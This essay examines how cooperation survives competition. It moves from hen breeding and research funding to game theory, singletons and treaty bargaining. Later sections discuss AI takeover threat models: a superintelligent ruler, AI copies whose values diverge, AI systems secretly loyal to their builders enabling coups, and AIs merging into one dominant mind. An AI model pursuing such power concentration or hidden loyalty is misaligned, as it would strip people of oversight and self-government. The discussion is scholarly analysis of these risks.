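Changing the criterion for selection greatly reduced deaths in a breeding experiment with laying hens. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began to breed White Leghorns for life in shared cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) reports that he caged each sire's offspring together, then kept or rejected the whole family. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth.

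Breeders who pick the best individual hens can get the opposite result. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review with Muir among its authors, explain this by splitting a hen's genetic value in two. One part is her effect on herself, and the other is her effect on each of her cage-mates. In a cage of n hens,

total value = effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

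Suppose an aggressive trait lets a hen lay 4 more eggs but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 1 fewer. The net effect on the cage is 4 − 8 = −4 eggs. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs will spread the trait, and when all nine hens in a cage have it, each will lay 4 fewer eggs than before. A breeder who compares whole cages instead will reject it. In experiments described in the review, selecting individual flour beetles to increase population size reduced it, and selecting the heaviest quail from groups of 16 unrelated birds made the next generation slightly lighter.

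Choosing by group works well only if the group's members are related, as they were in Muir's cages. An unrelated group that does well may include one aggressive bird among several peaceful ones, and a breeder who keeps the group keeps the aggressive bird's genes too. Related birds are more alike, so the group's record is better evidence about each bird. However, selecting related groups causes inbreeding, which breeders have to limit.

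Selection between groups is much harder to achieve without a breeder. According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, it is most effective when groups are small, closely related and rarely exchange members, and when a failed group leaves no survivors to join others. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare for it to explain much cooperation in nature, though some still dispute this. Firms often don't meet them either, because employees move between firms far more freely than hens move between cages, and a careless manager whose firm has failed can find work at another.

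### Criteria that cover only part of the system

Muir had complete control over which hens in his small population bred. Few people have that kind of power over a market or a profession, so Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, asked whether a change at one point would be enough. They left hiring unchanged, with the laboratories that had the most papers still producing the successors, but they made each study cost money. Once a laboratory had spent its initial funds, it needed grants to continue, and at every step a funder awarded a grant to one of ten randomly drawn applicants.

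When the funder chose the laboratory with the most publications, false findings took over, as before. Choosing at random slowed this but led to the same result, because a lottery does not offset the advantage that carelessness gives elsewhere. Choosing the most careful laboratory kept false findings rare, particularly when grants were small and laboratories needed many of them. Large grants weakened the effect because a laboratory that got lucky once could publish for a long time without applying again.

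The funder did not have to be strict or consistent. When grants were small, false findings became much rarer even if only a fifth of the money went to the most careful laboratories and the rest was given out at random. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates of 30 per cent or more cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent in many of the simulations. The successors still came from the laboratories with the most papers, but laboratories needed grants to write papers. These results count against Wilberg's claim that payoffs have to change everywhere at once.

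Improving journals was a less effective substitute. Publishing negative results helped only if they earned almost as much credit as positive ones, and peer review helped only if it caught nearly every error. In most of these cases, the published literature improved much more than the research done in laboratories. Reviewers rejected more of the false findings, but the researchers who submitted the most papers still got the jobs and kept producing false findings.

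The result probably overstates what real funders could achieve. This version of the model drops the assumption that careful work takes longer, which makes carefulness easier to sustain. It also lets the funder see each laboratory's true false-positive rate, whereas real funders can only guess at it from signs that applicants will learn to imitate. Smaldino and colleagues admit that rigour is hard to judge and that researchers would game any automatic measure of it. The low threshold is therefore more credible, since recognising terrible work is easier than ranking good work.

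### Repetition, neighbours and partners

Wilberg later softened his view. He now treats decline and cooperation as two possible outcomes of one system, and looks for the conditions that determine which one occurs. Three of these conditions don't change the fitness criterion, so each player still multiplies according to his own payoff.

Repetition is one way to change what selection rewards. Suppose that after every round there is a nine in ten chance that the same pair plays again, that the cooperators use tit-for-tat, and that the defectors always defect. Over a whole relationship, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 30 each, a defector earns 14 from a tit-for-tat player who earns 9, and two defectors earn 10 each. These payoffs have the same order as in a stag hunt. Tit-for-tat players spread once they are more than one-seventeenth of the population, or about 6 per cent. Once the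 defectors are gone, however, players who always cooperate do just as well as tit-for-tat players and may become common by chance, and a new defector could then exploit them.

Cooperators can also survive by living next to each other. In the standard model, each player has k neighbours, and helping one of them lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the neighbour's by b. When a player dies, the neighbours compete to fill the gap, and the more successful ones are more likely to win. Cooperation spreads if b/c is greater than k. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* derives conditions of this kind for weak selection, meaning that the game makes only a small difference to each player's success.

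The result depends on details that would be hard to check in a real society. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* reports that b/c has to exceed k + 2 if players imitate their neighbours instead of dying. If the whole population competes to reproduce and each new player then displaces a random neighbour, defectors always win. Cooperation fails in large groups whichever rule applies. On the polluted lake, a filter costs its owner a net $299 and brings $1 to each of 999 others, so the total benefit is about 3.3 times the cost, but it would have to be more than 999 times the cost for cooperation to succeed.

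Players who can choose their partners do not need to live near them. Let r measure how much more often cooperators meet each other than they would by chance, so that r is 0 if everybody meets at random and 1 if cooperators meet only cooperators. A cooperator receives b with probability r + (1 − r)x and always pays c. A defector receives b with probability (1 − r)x and pays nothing. The cooperator therefore does better when

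rb > c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, which biologists first used to explain why animals help their relatives. If help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up, r has to be above one-third. Partner choice raises r if players can find out who has cooperated and are able to leave those who have not. Buyers do this when they read inspection reports and switch to firms that test, so careful firms that would have closed may survive. Partner choice stops working when players would lose a lot by leaving, when reputations are false, or when a monopoly leaves nobody else to deal with.

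Partner choice also fails when the harm reaches everyone. A reader raised this objection with Wilberg, using the example of AI that kills everyone. Dealing only with careful people can't protect anyone from that, or from a ruined atmosphere. Wilberg accepted the point but replied that network effects are weaker in such games and do not vanish. The reader had also mentioned bargains outside the original game, which are a better answer. Countries could not avoid the damage that other countries' CFCs did to the ozone layer, but they could choose their trading partners, and the Montreal Protocol used that choice to penalize CFC use.

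Repetition, neighbourhoods and partner choice refute the claim that only a changed criterion or a dominant actor can help, if "criterion" means what players need in order to multiply. Muir changed that criterion when he began to count by cage instead of by hen, and so did the funder who paid for care. Repetition leaves it unchanged, because a tit-for-tat player in a long relationship still needs a high payoff of his own, and gets one. If the criterion instead counts as changed whenever cooperators come out ahead, the claim is true by definition, because under selection a type spreads only when it does better than average, and so every remedy that works changes the criterion. The claim is then useless as advice, because it doesn't distinguish between moving the petrol stations, helping the careful drivers find each other and giving everybody a larger tank.

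### Slack and limits on entry

The larger tank stands for slack, the resources a competitor has beyond what it needs to survive. Slack was the first of the four things that Alexander thought had protected human values so far. It matters in Alchian's account because a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones. Suppose careful firms have costs of 90 per unit, careless ones have costs of 80, and the price is 100. Both survive. If new firms push the price down to 85, the careful ones lose 5 on every unit and close. Nintil objects on similar grounds that Alexander's argument about capitalism assumes perfect competition, in which a firm that gives up any profit for other values goes under. Real markets are seldom like that.

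Slack delays selection but does not reverse it. At a price of 100 the careless firms earn 20 per unit and the careful ones 10, so the careless can expand faster even though no firm closes. If every player in the prisoner's dilemma receives an extra 10 regardless of what they do, the payoffs become 15, 13, 11 and 10. Under replicator dynamics, cooperators then fall from 90 per cent of the population to 84 per cent in four generations, instead of 48 per cent, and take about seventeen generations to fall to half. That may be long enough for somebody to change what selection rewards. But slack also makes customers pay 100 when they could have paid 85, and it shelters incompetent firms as well as conscientious ones.

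Limits on entry can preserve slack. A cap on the number of firms keeps prices up, but it doesn't favour careful firms, so it only delays the effects of selection pressure. A licence that requires every new firm to test its products changes the selection criterion at the point of entry, so it covers newcomers who never signed an agreement. It does not cover variants that arise among existing firms, such as a careful firm that appoints a careless manager, unless inspectors can also revoke the licence. Both kinds of limit can undermine partner choice, because customers with few suppliers find it harder to leave a bad one, and those suppliers have an incentive to ask for rules that keep out a better competitor.

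Carlsmith's answer to locusts is also to limit entry. Since they can't be bargained with, others have to stop them from arising or from growing large enough to matter. A ban in one country would do little if they could grow in another and come back stronger, so it would have to hold everywhere and permanently. Carlsmith finds that frightening too. Whoever enforced the ban would have to predict which new types were dangerous and suppress them while they were still small, and might suppress harmless experiments as well.

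## A single dominant actor as a remedy

A worldwide, permanent ban on dangerous types needs an enforcer that nobody can defeat or escape. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) calls such an enforcer a singleton, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a moral code that everybody followed and enforced on one another, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, such as Alexander's Gardener. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

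### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers. To save effort, they buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from separate suppliers. Those who do everything themselves are less efficient and lose out. In the end the economy may consist of specialised modules, none of them conscious, with nobody left to enjoy its wealth. In a second scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, music and friendship no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to expect either future or to rule it out.

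If such types are fitter, people can either stop them from appearing or change what makes a type fit. Bostrom thinks the first method cannot work alone. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but new traits also come from learning, enhancement and unexpected combinations of modules. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure. Blocking every new trait would require a society in which nobody could experiment.

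He therefore prefers taxes and subsidies, which don't require the government to eliminate anybody. Suppose a mindless worker produces 100 and a conscious one 80 from the same resources, and each type grows in proportion to its income. The government taxes each mindless worker 10 and divides the money among the conscious workers. When the types are equally common, both end up with 90 and their shares of the population stay the same. If conscious workers fall to a quarter of the population, each receives a subsidy of 30 and has 110, so their share recovers.

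Suppose another country has only mindless workers and no such tax. It produces 100 per worker, while the country with the tax produces 90. If both reinvest everything, the taxing country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about a quarter after ten rounds. Selection now acts on countries instead of workers. A government that foresees this may drop the policy long before its country falls behind. Bostrom concludes that only an actor without rivals could keep such a policy.

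Near-complete control would not be enough to keep a single actor dominant. If a union covering 99 per cent of the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year and the remaining 1 per cent grew by 5, the outsiders would overtake it in about 240 years. Computerised minds that could copy themselves within days would need far less time.

Bostrom partly acknowledges a weak point in the argument. A country can be outcompeted by losing everything or by holding a shrinking share of a growing total. If its borders held, the country with the tax could keep its way of life indefinitely while others took most of the universe. Bostrom would still call that a disaster because of the wasted opportunity, and he doubts that the borders would hold. But someone who mainly wants worthwhile lives to continue somewhere has less reason to want a singleton than he does.

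### Conquest, union and narrow authority

A dominant actor could arise by force or by agreement, and it could control everything or only one field.

| | Conquest | Binding union | Narrow authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | One state, firm or machine overpowers the rest | Rivals merge and give up the right to leave | Rivals stay independent but let one body control entry and growth in a field |
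| What it must detect | Any resistance | Members preparing to cheat or leave | Unlicensed newcomers and hidden growth |
| What it must prevent | Rebellion, and rivals catching up | Secession | Evasion, even by its strongest members |
| Who competes inside it | Generals, ministers and heirs | Member governments and parties | Officials, and firms seeking their favour |

A threat that multiplies is hard to detect in time. Suppose a dangerous type starts at one-millionth of the size of everything else and doubles every week, so that it matches the rest after 20 weeks. An inspector with a 10 per cent chance of finding it each week will miss it for all 20 weeks in about 12 cases out of 100. One with a 50 per cent chance will miss it in about one case in a million. If a hundred such types appear every year, the first inspector will miss about 12 a year and the second about one every 10,000 years.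 An authority that has to last for millennia therefore needs very intrusive inspection, even if it governs only a narrow field.

A dominant actor needs enough force to stop the strongest member of the group, and it could use that force for other purposes. Carlsmith raises this concern about the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he does not advocate doing so. Carlsmith asks what else an actor with that power could do.

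Competition continues inside all three forms. Alexander described a monarch as somebody outside every system, who has already won every contest and so has no incentive to sacrifice what he values. Readers objected that a monarch depends on generals and officials who could replace him. Suppose half of a ruler's ministers care mainly about keeping office and have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each purge, while the others care mainly about the public and have an 80 per cent chance. After ten purges, fewer than a quarter of the surviving ministers are public-spirited, so the court still selects for ambition even though the ruler has ended competition between states.

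An AI ruler might avoid this by sending out copies of itself instead of generals. Millidge, an AI researcher who discussed the idea in a keynote talk in December 2025, thinks disloyal generals and tax collectors are the main reason no ancient empire took over the world. But copies several light-years apart could exchange only a few thoughts in a decade, and their values might diverge. Some might start reproducing for their own benefit, which he compares to cancer. Bostrom proposes giving every copy a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and requiring that its descendants share it. The singleton could also postpone distant settlement until it knew how to guarantee this. The remedy is safe only if the singleton has already solved the hardest problem, which is how to reliably set the values of other minds.

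### When there is nobody outside

Bostrom writes that the main disadvantage of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". Unlike a badly run country, a bad singleton has no neighbours that could draw away its people, give it inventions or politics to copy, or defeat it in war. He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies within its borders, although they would exist only as long as it allowed them to.

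In an Econlib (2005) summary of his essay on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Killing fell sharply after Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao, and Hitler lost a war. Caplan thinks a regime survives only if its future leaders remain committed, so it would like to shield them from foreign ideas. But while freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would not face this dilemma, so he regards movement towards one as the great political danger. He regards anything that solves the problem of succession as the great technological danger, and a machine that never died would solve it because it would not need a successor.

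A hypothetical calculation shows how much neighbours matter. Suppose that in any century a decent government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny with freer neighbours has a 50 per cent chance of ending. In a world of many countries, about one in six would be a tyranny in the long run. Now suppose a single world government has the same 10 per cent risk, but its tyranny would never end because it has no neighbours. The chance that the world is still free would be 35 per cent after ten centuries and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. For a 90 per cent chance of staying free for fifty centuries, the government would have to reduce the risk to about 0.2 per cent per century.

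Defenders of a singleton can reply that a divided world may also suffer an irreversible loss. If it runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century, for example, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty centuries. The essay *Singleton* argues that a single world government would reduce most of the large threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable tyranny would be another such threat. The choice depends on whether extinction in a divided world or stable tyranny under a singleton is more likely, and nobody has good evidence about either.

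In an Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance, which he called guesswork, that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could persuade people to accept a world government that made this possible. *Stable totalitarianism* treats the danger as less urgent than some others because several unlikely things would have to happen first, beginning with dominance over a large part of the world. Setting up a world government to prevent other disasters would complete that first step.

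Even a democratic world government would lack some of the checks that national democracies have. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people could not escape its policies by moving abroad, and predicts that voters' ignorance would do more damage than it does in a single country.

Carlsmith worries about the ambition behind the Gardener. Alexander admits that central control risks a Stalin and that its absence leaves people stuck in traps, but he still chooses the Gardener. Carlsmith observes that people who fear a power-hungry AI may want the same universal control for a ruler with better values. Viewed abstractly enough, the AI and the ruler differ only in their values. He thinks this view discards lessons that people learned from actual tyrannies, such as the worth of individual rights, pluralism and checks on power.

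In his 2025 talk he compared suppressing future rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who favour control tend to imagine it used wisely, but it might be incompetent, or work like a guild and keep out better newcomers. His own answer to locusts depends on such control, so he objects to treating its costs as small, rather than to control itself.

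### Coordination without a ruler

Richard Ngo replies to Alexander that coordination does not require centralising power. Alexander's essay suggests a single scale, with Moloch at one end and a gardener who decides everything at the other. Ngo compares coordination to technology. People had to invent limited liability companies, and free speech and democracy seemed wrong to most people before they tried them. A good idea then needs years of practical work with everyone it affects, much as a steam engine did. The idea also has to resist hijacking, since fascist and communist leaders won power by praising unity.

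The irrigation systems that Ostrom studied support Ngo's approach, as does the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country joined without a world government. But the people in these cases could try a rule, see it fail and change it. His approach offers less protection against a danger that has to be stopped the first time it appears.

His disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it looks. If a network of treaties or a shared moral code became strong enough to stop every challenger, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without a capital or a ruler. But it would have to be inescapable, and many of Caplan's fears would apply to it.

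### Competition among rough equals

Millidge questions the assumption that competition destroys values. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few different ways to live, yet they have not become a single species. When one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Humans also evolved under intense competition, and they developed affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. Millidge thinks this happened because cooperative groups beat people who fight alone, but cooperation survives only if members want to maintain it and punish those who don't. He thinks slack protects values poorly, because most random changes in a population without selection pressure do not lead to anything good.

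He names six conditions for this to happen, and discusses how AI might affect them.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperative values | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain its strongest member | One system may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides benefit from trade | AIs with a single goal each may have little to trade |
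| A need to prevent cheating | Honesty and anger at cheats help to maintain trust | AIs that can read one another's thoughts may not need these values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories make cheating costlier |
| Good communication | Groups can negotiate | AIs could share their internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Minds rely on general rules such as "do not steal" | A powerful mind could calculate each time whether stealing pays |

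A dominant actor removes the first condition. An actor with 30 per cent of all power is stronger than any of seven rivals with 10 per cent each but weaker than the seven together, so it has a reason to cooperate with them. An actor with 60 per cent has no such reason. Its behaviour then depends on the values it started with, which is why Millidge considers getting those values right so important if a singleton emerges.

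Readers of the talk pointed out that cooperating out of self-interest differs from caring about a friend. A mind that cooperates only out of self-interest will abandon its partner when cooperation no longer benefits it. Another reader noted that humans have learned to cooperate with humans of similar power, but have treated other species much worse. This is a serious problem for the hope that competition among AIs will protect people, because people may be much less powerful than the AIs. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded that AIs might cooperate widely without including humans.

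Carlsmith is similarly unsure whether goodness and competitiveness would stay linked. He worries that when two things usually occur together, strong selection for only one of them can produce it without the other. He thinks consciousness might survive if every intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that efficient things would be beautiful. Cooperation might bring some kindness, but he expects little of it to reach the weak. Human history is a single case of competition producing things we value, and we judge the result by values that came from the same process.

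Rough equality among AIs may not last. Millidge expects that AIs could merge into larger minds, and that joining the largest might eventually be better for an AI than staying out. He suspects that everything may end in a singleton. Unlike a conqueror, a mind that grows by persuading others to join has to offer them something they value, which is a reason to prefer a binding union to conquest. But a union helps the weak only a little, because a newcomer with 1 per cent of the bargaining power may find that its wishes get 1 per cent of the weight in the combined mind.

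### One AI project

Several proposals since 2024 would put advanced AI under the control of one organisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as people at all intellectual tasks. The aim was to do this before China, so the project would have been one competitor in a race and could have become dominant only by winning. *A Narrow Path*, which the head of the campaign group ControlAI and several colleagues published in October 2024, instead proposed a twenty-year ban on superintelligence, a shared laboratory and international limits on computing power. This is close to a narrow authority over entry and growth.

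*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 paper from the research group Forethought, examined a merger of American and allied efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. A merger would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China, and its effect on security against theft was unclear. The paper leaned against a merger mainly because a single project would concentrate power and face fewer checks from competitors.

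*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why the risk of concentrated power may be new. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. If AI systems could do that work, a dictator would no longer need their consent. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to whoever built them, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful ones. The paper recommends rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions instead of one.

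Such a seizure of power need not look like a coup at first. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that a leader can make each step so ambiguous that the safest choice for almost everyone is to do nothing. By the time resistance is clearly justified, it may be too late. The record of stable democracies is not very reassuring either, because there are few independent cases. Chile was a stable democracy until 1973, and Argentina was among the richest countries in the world before its long series of coups. An AI project founded by agreement could therefore become a conqueror without its members ever deciding to let it.

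The prospect of a dominant project also changes how rivals behave. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force is dangerous when others still have significant power, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rival states would sabotage such an attempt. Rivals also find it harder to cooperate, because a side that expects to win everything with one successful defection has no retaliation to fear.

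### Which mechanisms need one

A dominant actor is excessive in a stag hunt, because an inspector with no power to punish can often assure each player that the others will cooperate.

A benevolent dominant actor could solve a prisoner's dilemma by penalizing defection. On the polluted lake, this would be more than is needed, since the thousand farmers can pay for their own policing. The case for a dominant actor is much stronger when a defector is too powerful for the others to punish or can win everything with a single move. Even then, the actor needs power only over that kind of defection.

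Limiting positional competition requires a rule that binds the contestants, and a school, a sports league or a national government can usually impose one. Creating a universal ruler would add another contest, over who rules. In the standard model of contests, rivals spend in proportion to the prize, and permanent control of the world would be the largest prize ever contested. A union that divided power among its members in advance would reduce the wasted spending because rivals would have less to gain from winning, as they do when the loser gets part of a prize.

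Bostrom's argument is strongest for selection pressure, but only if the worse type grows faster, can harm or displace people elsewhere, and those people can neither defend themselves nor profit by dealing only with each other. Local rules may be enough unless all three conditions hold. If they do, some authority has to cover everyone, but it only needs to control entry and dangerous growth. Having such an authority is still not sufficient, because it must also prevent the same kind of selection among its own officials, and no outsider can correct it when it fails.

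## Whether one name for all of them misleads strategy

Alexander uses one name for three problems that need different remedies. The farmers on the lake needed a fine, the stag hunters needed confidence in each other, and the careful laboratories needed a funder who paid for care. The shared name does no harm if people still ask which kind of problem they have, but some critics think it discourages them from asking. Others reply that the problems are alike, either because one process drives them or because every attempt at cooperation goes through the same stages.

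### Fitting the institution to the game

Carlsmith objected that *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate problems that every competitor wants solved from real conflicts of value. The distinction affects how to treat a rival. Refusing to join an arms race may persuade a reluctant rival to hold back too, but it will not persuade a rival who wants to race. People who regard every harmful competition as a coordination failure may keep offering deals to a rival who does not want one.

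Scholars of international relations had already sorted the problems that competitors do want solved into different types. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, restates a distinction he first published in 1982. In a prisoner's dilemma, states have to collaborate, which means defining what counts as cheating and watching for it. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the world market, therefore had elaborate rules for monitoring and enforcement.

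In other cases, states only need to coordinate. They want to avoid the same disaster, and once they agree on how, nobody gains by departing from the agreement. For example, air traffic controllers and pilots on international flights must be able to speak English if they share no other language. A pilot who ignored this rule would endanger himself. Coordination agreements need little policing for this reason, and also because a state that dislikes a rule breaks it openly to press the others to change it, whereas a state that exceeds its coffee quota tries to hide it.

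Stein is too optimistic in thinking that a stag hunt needs even less, and that knowing each other's preferences should be enough because each side wants to cooperate if the other does. The students in Van Huyck's experiments all knew the payoffs, and most large groups still ended up at the lowest level of effort.

In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticised the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action. He argued that coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas have different implications for how formal an institution should be, how stable it is and what part a dominant power plays in it. In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin (1992) concluded that multilateral organisations can be an efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. If she is right, an organisation that works well for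 setting technical standards is a poor model for one that has to stop states from cheating.

Ngo objects that blaming "Moloch" treats a lack of cooperation as a cause. In his dialogue, Mot, the Canaanite god of death, is responsible for the lack of technology, and so for every uncured disease. Mot explains nothing, because diseases stay uncured until somebody does the hard work of finding a cure. Ngo thinks cooperation takes the same kind of work, and that blaming an enemy makes people look for a single decisive blow against it. He is wary even of the term "coordination failure", because it suggests a clear line between enough coordination and too little. He compares this to calling every car that cannot exceed 80 miles per hour a failure of technology.

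The comparison with technology fits treaties and companies, which somebody had to invent, better than it fits selection pressure. In the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, a single defector can eventually destroy a whole population of cooperators, whereas a missing invention does not destroy the inventions people already have.

### One process

Wilberg gives a similar reply to Ngo in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. He argues that the replicator equation describes a force in much the same sense as the equations for gravity, so "Moloch" can be the name of a real cause. He also finds this process throughout Alexander's essay, which compares history to a river running downhill to the sea and later equates Moloch with a god whose agents are capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas.

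Critics of Alexander point out that the world is full of cooperation. Wilberg answers that this may be temporary. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals there have plenty to eat until it is gone, and he suggests that people may be living off fossil fuels in the same way. This makes the theory hard to test, since any amount of cooperation today is compatible with it. The theory also needs to explain cooperation that does not depend on a surplus, such as that of the tit-for-tat players who could spread from about 6 per cent of a population without one.

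Wilberg's reading may be the best account of what Alexander meant, but it is a weak defence of the name as people use it. If "Moloch" meant only selection pressure, it would no longer apply to the polluted lake or to many arms races.

The name "Moloch" can also be useful even if it is inaccurate. Ngo would keep it as a rallying cry, and he accepts that blaming an abstract force is better than blaming each other. A government will probably negotiate more willingly if it believes its rival is trapped in the same race than if it believes its rival is wicked. But the name can also excuse people who deserve blame. Companies that lobby to keep their subsidies are not trapped, and calling the result Moloch draws attention away from them.

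### Bargaining and enforcement

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) makes a stronger case for treating the problems together. Fearon thinks scholars waste effort deciding which two-player game best describes a dispute. States can nearly always write a treaty in several ways and disagree about which is best, so they have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them, whether the subject is trade, weapons or pollution.

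In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, each of which divides a benefit of 1 per year. The first state gets a share x under the deal it prefers and a smaller share y under the other. Each state holds out for its favourite until one gives in. Meanwhile they lose c₁ and c₂ per year by not cooperating. The rate at which they discount the future is r, so a low r means that they care a lot about later years. If they do not settle at once, they can expect to wait

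(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

years for a deal. Suppose x is 0.6, y is 0.4, and each state loses 0.1 a year without a deal. If r is 10 per cent, they can expect to wait two years. If r is 2 per cent, they can expect to wait ten, because a better deal is worth more to states that care about the distant future.

The same concern for the future makes a deal easier to enforce. Suppose a state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other side notices, after which neither cooperates again. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the state with the smaller share will keep the deal if the other side would notice cheating in less than about four years. At 2 per cent, it will keep the deal even if noticing takes more than eighteen years. Patience therefore helps enforcement but makes bargaining harder, and the standard theory of repeated games included only the first effect.

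Fearon uses this to explain the arms race of the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time, so the theory of repeated games predicted that they would strengthen verification and cooperate. Instead, American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they thought they could get. In June 1955 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. On Fearon's reading, Dulles thought the race was costly but expected better terms if he waited. Distrust and poor monitoring were also obstacles, but Fearon thinks they were not the main one.

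States have little reason to bargain hard over a deal that nobody can enforce, because they can sign it and ignore it. An easily reached agreement may therefore be a bad sign. *Don't Be Bewitched by Paris Climate Change Deal*, an article in the Columbia Climate School's State of the Planet, reports Barrett's view that governments managed to agree on the 2015 climate treaty because its targets were voluntary and it had no means of enforcement.

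Fearon shows that sorting disputes by the game they resemble can hide the quarrel over terms, but sorting still matters in his model, which assumes that a state gains in the short run by cheating. If the cheat's payoff fell from 1.5 a year to 0.3, less than the smaller share under either deal, no state would want to cheat and only the bargaining would remain. The size of that payoff still separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. The model also has two permanent players, so it cannot represent firms that go bankrupt or newcomers that never took part in the bargaining.

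Rivals who care only about rank gain nothing from mutual cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave a gap of 0 between the players, so players who want only to be as far ahead as possible have no reason to prefer cooperation. Stein concludes that such players have no interests in common. The rivals who gained from a spending cap in the contest model could agree to it only because they also valued the money they saved.

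### Several mechanisms in one industry

One industry can contain all four mechanisms at once. In a hypothetical market of a hundred firms that make electric heaters, each firm earns 10 a year before paying for safety tests, which cost 4. A firm that skips the tests can expect a fine of 5. Testing leaves a firm with 6 and skipping leaves it with 5, so every manager tests.

Then a retail chain offers shelf space worth 20 a year to the half of the firms that launch their new models first. If everyone tests, each firm has an even chance of a place. A firm that skips its tests can launch earlier, which raises its chance to three in four and is worth another 5 on average. Skipping now gains 9 and still costs 5 in fines, so the managers skip. Once they all do, each firm is back to an even chance. Because of the contest for rank, a fine that used to be large enough is now too small.

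A few managers refuse to skip tests. Their firms now get a place only one time in four, so they earn 10 − 4 + 5 = 11 on average, while the others earn about 10 − 5 + 10 = 15. Both kinds of firm can survive. But a price war that costs every firm 12 a year leaves the careless firms with 3 and the careful ones with a loss of 1. The careful firms close, and new founders copy the careless ones. The managers' choices have removed the spare profit that protected their more careful rivals.

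Selection then makes it harder to restore trust. Suppose the chain ends its offer and the government adjusts the fine until the managers are in a stag hunt, in which a willing manager tests if he expects more than two-thirds of the firms to do so. Before the price war, 80 of the 100 managers were willing, and an inspector who reported this would have got all 80 to test. Managers who would never test have since replaced 20 of them. If the inspector now truthfully reports that 60 are willing, those 60 will not test.

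Selection pressure can also reduce the need for fines. If customers abandon brands whose heaters catch fire, careless firms go bankrupt and the government can use smaller ones.

The most important mechanism often depends on the period in question. Managers can change their minds within weeks, while bankruptcies take years to change an industry. If a tenth of the remaining careful managers copied their careless rivals every three months, half would have done so in less than two years. If bankruptcy were the only mechanism and closed 5 per cent of the remaining careful firms each year, it would take about fourteen years to close half of them. A regulator who has three years to fix the industry should therefore concentrate on what managers choose, but one writing a rule to last for decades also has to consider which firms survive.

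A problem can also change type over time. Stein gives the example of shortwave radio. Sharing the band was once a coordination problem, which countries handled by registering the frequencies they used and avoiding those already taken. As the number of countries grew, the band filled up and some latecomers risked having no frequency. They preferred broadcasting with interference to not broadcasting, because the other broadcaster might give up. This gave them a reason to break the old rules, and they demanded planned allocation instead.

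### Four questions

People rarely know the payoffs in a real dispute, so they need rougher ways to find out which mechanism is at work. Four questions can help.

If a party would hold back when sure that the others would, it needs assurance. Otherwise, it may be in a prisoner's dilemma and have a reason to accept a pact with penalties, or it may prefer the race, in which case someone else has to restrain it. How a party acted when it was well informed about its rivals is better evidence of its preferences than what it says now.

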